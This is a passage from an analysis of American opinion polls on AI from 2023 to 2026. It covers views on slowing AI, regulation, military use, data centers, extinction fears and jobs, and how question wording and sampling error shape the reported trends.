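AIPI's results on slowing AI are better supported. AI Impacts listed two versions of the question. In one, 72% favored slowing AI and 12% favored going faster. In the other, which followed brief arguments, 82% favored going "slowly and deliberately" and 8% favored speeding up. The 72% to 8% in AIPI's release matches neither version, so someone may have mixed up the two. But very few people in YouGov's own polls want AI to go faster either. YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) put "too fast" at 71% in May 2026. In July, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly.

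AIPI also asked about particular rules, which the editorial polls of August 2023 had not done. *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* reports its September survey of 1,118 voters, conducted by YouGov. In it, 77% supported a law making political advertisers disclose their use of AI, and 10% opposed it. Voters favoured holding AI companies liable for harm by 73% to 11%, and creating a government body to audit AI by 64% to 14%. Tougher measures got less support. In another AIPI poll, according to AI Impacts, 49% supported a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research and 25% opposed it, compared with the 57% who favoured a six-month pause in YouGov's own poll.

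News reports included less and less of this background. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) attributed the July poll to a new think tank, said YouGov had conducted it, and noted at the end that the institute "favors a cautious approach". Tech Newsday's *Americans worried about AI risks* (2023), which drew on Axios, kept both names but left out the institute's position. It also called the voters "Americans" and said they were particularly worried about malicious uses, although the figures it gave next were about a threat to human existence and an accidental catastrophe. Neither report called it simply a YouGov poll, but most readers would have recognized only YouGov's name. The Hill's *Most Americans share negative view of Trump AI posts* credited "a YouGov survey" for the results on the president's videos, but YouGov had designed that poll itself.

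### The military and data centers in 2026

In March 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the Department of Defense were publicly arguing over how the military could use Anthropic's tools. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In that month's Economist/YouGov poll, 44% of respondents said AI companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their tools, and 25% said the military should be able to use them any way it wants, according to YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US* (2026).

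Democrats sided with the companies by 64% to 10%, and Republicans with the military by 47% to 24%. The parties had been much closer on regulation in general. Naming the military and a company in dispute with the administration probably brought in loyalties that have little to do with AI. Views of AI mattered too. People who expected it to harm society backed the companies by 52% to 18%, while those who expected it to do good were about evenly divided.

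Americans agree far more about data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. An Economist/YouGov poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* found that 60% opposed a new one in their community and 24% favoured it. YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) reported that by the end of August 2026 nearly two-thirds were opposed, and that 51% thought building data centers was bad for the country while 20% thought it was good.

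This opposition doesn't reliably show how people feel about AI itself. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that opposition to a local data center had risen 12 points since March, while expectations of AI and views on regulating it had hardly changed. Many opponents are thinking about the effects on their own area. In a Gallup poll cited by RealClearPolling, half of those concerned about local construction mentioned the drain on resources, and 18% mentioned water.

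## How concern about extinction, society and jobs changed from 2024 to 2026

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans whether AI will end the human race, harm society or reduce the number of jobs. Concern has both risen and fallen since 2023, so a comparison of two polls can show growing alarm or no change, depending on which two are chosen.

### Concern about extinction

In the April 2023 retest, 46% were concerned that AI would end the human race. YouGov found that the share was 39% in March 2024 and 36% late that year, as the trade publication MarketingProfs reported. YouGov then reported a rise from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June. In spring 2026, the share was 45% (YouGov, 2026).

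| Interviews | Respondents | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 7–11, 2023 | 1,000 | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| March 14–18, 2024 | 1,073 | 15% | 24% | 39% |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 1,110 | – | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | 37% |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

YouGov's articles on the March 2024 and June 2025 polls credit Orth and Bialik as contributors. The spring 2026 figures come from a results file with no named author.

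Polls of this size have a margin of error of about 4 points. A comparison between two of them picks up the chance error in both, so its margin is wider:

√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7

With the 3.8-point margin of error that YouGov printed in spring 2026, the margin for a change between two polls is about 5.4 points. The rise from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June 2025 barely exceeds that. Rounding makes it less certain, since the unrounded figures could be 37.4% and 42.6%, a rise of only 5.2 points. The June 2025 figure can't be distinguished from the 46% of April 2023 or the 39% of March 2024.

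Concern dipped after April 2023, then rose by 8 points in about a year from March 2025, returning to its level of three years earlier. Whether concern appears to have risen or stayed the same therefore depends on which date the comparison starts from.

Testing all six polls together avoids having to choose a starting date. Their average is 41%. If concern had really stayed at that level, a typical poll would have missed it by about 2 points (4 divided by 1.96, or 2.04). Squaring the actual misses, adding them up and dividing by the square of the typical miss gives

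(5² + 2² + 5² + 4² + 2² + 4²) / 2.04² ≈ 21.6

Chance alone would produce about 5 on average, and would produce a number this high less than once in a thousand times. So either opinion really dipped and recovered, or something about the surveys changed.

The surveys placed the question differently. In April 2023 YouGov asked about AI after a series of questions on the end of the human race. In the spring 2026 results file, the question is the last of 30 and comes just after one about whether people trust military leaders or AI systems more with deadly force. YouGov left another 55 questions out of the file. Question order could easily have shifted the results by a few points in either direction.

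The share who were very concerned ranged only from 15% to 18% in the four polls with a published split, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Concern returned even as belief in superhuman AI declined. In YouGov's first poll of April 2023, 63% thought AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so. That fell to 58% in March 2024 and 54% in spring 2026. More people may now fear what AI can do without being smarter than humans, though 19% answered "not sure" in 2026.

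The newest figures suggest that politics explains part of the recovery. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. The 19-point rise among liberals is too large to attribute to chance, even in a subgroup of about 250. If liberals are about a quarter of adults, that rise alone would add nearly 5 points to the national figure. However, some of it could come from worried people who didn't call themselves liberal in 2023 but do now.

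Other 2026 polls also show a partisan gap that was missing in 2023. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

### Good or bad for society

The June 2025 article reported that the share expecting AI to harm society had "steadily increased", from 34% in December 2024 to 47%. That 13-point rise is well beyond chance, but the share had been 42% in March 2024, so the rise since then was 5 points.

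| Date | What YouGov asked about | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Effects AI was having | 35% | – |
| August 2023 | Effects, "mostly or entirely" good or bad | 37% | 20% |
| March 2024 | Future effects | 42% | 27% |
| December 2024 | Future effects | 34% | – |
| March 2025 | Future effects | 40% | – |
| April 2025 | Future effects | 41% | – |
| June 2025 | Future effects | 47% | 26% |
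| August 2025 | Future effects | – | 32% |
| February–March 2026 | Effects AI has had | 43% | 29% |
| March–April 2026 | Future effects | 46% | 31% |

A person can think that AI has done little harm so far and still expect it to do a lot, so the 35% from June 2023 and the 43% from early 2026, which came from differently worded questions, aren't directly comparable with the other figures. The August 2023 version also required a stronger answer, "mostly" bad rather than "somewhat" bad.

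Americans appear to have been unusually unconcerned about AI in December 2024. The extinction figure from those weeks, probably from the same survey, is also the lowest in its series. MarketingProfs reported that 72% were not concerned about losing their jobs or hours to AI, so at most 28% were concerned, compared with around 35% in YouGov's other polls. The public may have been less worried that winter, or the sample may have been unrepresentative. Any trend that starts there will look steep. Even without that poll, the other five extinction readings vary more than chance would usually allow.

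YouGov (2025) found in August 2025 that 32% of Americans expected AI to have positive effects on society, up from 26% in June. The share was 31% the following spring. Compared with March 2024, slightly more people now expect good effects, slightly more expect bad ones, and fewer are unsure. Frequent users remain the most hopeful. In June 2025, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to be good for society, and 27% expected it to be bad.

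In the May 2026 Economist/YouGov poll, 51% of respondents were pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society and 25% were optimistic. Pessimists outnumbered optimists in every age group. 71% said AI development was moving too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow. These three shares add up to 100%, so they don't include people who were unsure, which may be one reason the July figure for "too fast" was lower, at 63%.

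Much of the pessimism in May seems to have been about money. Of all respondents, 64% thought AI was unlikely to create economic gains that benefit everyone, and 69% of them were pessimistic about AI in general. Three months earlier, YouGov (2026) had found that 54% said companies were investing too much in AI and 4% said too little.

### Jobs

Workers' expectations about jobs in their own industries have swung more than any other answer in the series. The share expecting AI to reduce those jobs rose from 29% in March 2023 to 41% and then to 48% in August 2024. It fell to 31% in June 2025 and was back at 41% in spring 2026.

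Only employed people answered this question, about 500 of the 1,099 in the 2026 poll. Assuming weights as uneven as that poll's, the margin of error is about 5.6 points for a single result and 8 points for the difference between two. The 17-point fall and the 10-point recovery both exceed the 8-point margin.

It seems unlikely that so many workers changed their minds twice, because worry about their own jobs barely changed. YouGov asked workers how concerned they were that AI would cause them to lose their job or have their hours or pay cut. The share who were concerned was 35% in July 2023, 35% in March 2024, 34% in August 2024, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in spring 2026. Workers can expect their industry to shrink and still feel safe in it, but if nearly half had really expected cuts in 2024, and a third of those had then stopped expecting them, worry about their own jobs should have changed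 too. People may answer the industry question without much conviction, so that earlier questions or the week's news can change their answers.

Expectations for the country as a whole have been steadier since 2025. About 63% of Americans told YouGov in both September 2025 and February 2026 that AI would reduce the number of jobs in the United States, and 64% said so in spring 2026, up from 46% in January 2023. Most of that increase probably came before autumn 2025. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) recorded a rise from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, and 62% had already told YouGov in August 2025 that AI would destroy more jobs than it created.

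In spring 2026, only 2% of Americans said they had lost a job, hours or pay because of AI, and 74% said this had not happened to them or anyone they knew.

More people were worried when the question covered more than their current job. In August 2025, 22% of workers were very or fairly worried about AI's impact on their current job, while 35% of people who had not retired were worried about their future career. In the May 2026 Economist/YouGov poll, 51% were very or somewhat worried that AI would replace jobs they and their families depended on. This rose to 60% among adults under 30, although young people were the least likely to say that AI was moving too fast. People with family incomes under $50,000 were more worried than those with higher incomes (56% to 47%).

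Of people who were very worried about jobs in their family, 74% were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects, compared with 35% of those who weren't worried at all. We can't tell from these figures which opinion came first.

### How the question changes the answer

The share of Americans who appear to fear extinction from AI ranges from about a sixth to almost three-quarters, depending on the question.

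The lowest figure, 16%, comes from August 2025, when YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. AI ranked behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). Six weeks earlier, 43% had said they were concerned about AI ending the human race. The two results don't conflict, because people could be concerned about AI and still think three other causes were more likely.

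Asking people to choose from a list also changes who seems to be afraid. Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to pick climate change (56% to 12%), which used up one of their choices, and slightly less likely to pick AI (12% to 18%, a gap that could be chance). YouGov soon found liberals much more concerned than conservatives, which this poll alone would not suggest.

Polls on how likely AI is to cause human extinction have given widely different results. In October 2025, a YouGov poll for Yahoo found that 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. In the April 2023 retest, 44% had called extinction by AI at least somewhat likely, but the questions were worded too differently for the 9-point gap to show a rise. When the magazine The Argument polled voters in mid-2026, only about a quarter thought extinction was likely, and 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

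In early 2026 YouGov asked 2,177 people how concerned they were that "a technology", rather than AI specifically, would end the human race. The article reporting the results, which credits Bialik but not Orth, says 41% were concerned. A month later, 45% were concerned about AI. Since AI is a technology, at least as many people should have been concerned when asked the broader question. The difference is small enough to be chance, but a similar inconsistency appeared in April 2023, when more people were concerned about AI ending humanity than about humanity ending.

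*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which Quinnipiac University Poll published on September 30, reported the highest figure, with 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Like "could eventually" in AIPI's 2023 question, the word "potential" lets people say yes without expecting humanity to end. Some of the 28-point difference from YouGov's spring figure could be a real increase over the summer, but that can't be separated from the effect of the wording. Brian O'Neill, an associate professor of computer science at Quinnipiac, said people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening them.

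That same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted development slowed rather than stopped. That worry covers harms far short of human extinction, so the result doesn't show that most Americans fear extinction either.

### Pew and Gallup

Some members of Pew's randomly recruited panel answer by phone, so Pew can reach people who would never join an online panel like YouGov's. Pew regularly asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both, but this question doesn't mention extinction. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned and 9% were more excited (Pew Research Center, 2026).

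A year earlier, 50% had been more concerned than excited. The change since then is too small to stand out from sampling error. Pew's margin of error is 1.8 points, and if it was similar in 2025, a change would have to exceed about 2.5 points. The share who were more excited than concerned has barely moved either, from 11% in August 2024 to 10% and then 9%. Most of the souring happened earlier. In 2021, only 37% were more concerned and 18% more excited, according to TechSpot's *Pew survey* (2026).

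Pew's figures therefore give little evidence that general worry rose sharply between 2025 and 2026. Fear of extinction could still have risen, because someone already more concerned than excited can become far more frightened without changing their answer. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) did report growing worry about job losses, and growing concern among young adults in particular.

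The trend in Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University is more like YouGov's. Attitudes to AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, most of all among young adults (Gallup, 2026). On several tasks, people moved from thinking AI does better than humans to thinking it does about as well. The share who think AI does better rose only for helping students with homework, from 26% to 29%. Gallup measured confidence in AI more than fear of it, but the timing roughly fits a dip in concern that ended in 2025.

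### How others used the figures

News reports have mostly covered YouGov's polls one at a time. MarketingProfs led with the accurate finding that more than a third of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race, but did not mention that the share had been 46% the year before. It added that concern was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. In March 2024, 10% of YouGov's respondents described themselves that way. If that group was about as large in late 2024, the 49% comes from about 110 people and has a margin of error of roughly 12 points.

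The choice of starting date also matters in coverage of other pollsters. TechSpot compared Pew's 52% with its 2021 figure of 37%, a rise of 15 points. The rise from 2025 was only 2 points.

*Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?*, from Our World in Data, a research site that charts long-term trends, uses two surveys that YouGov repeats regularly, one on how worried workers are about automation of their own jobs and the other on whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. It describes comparable long-run data on AI opinion as rare. YouGov's extinction question would have made a more dramatic chart but a harder one to interpret, because YouGov had asked it nationally only a handful of times, at uneven intervals and with different questions before it.
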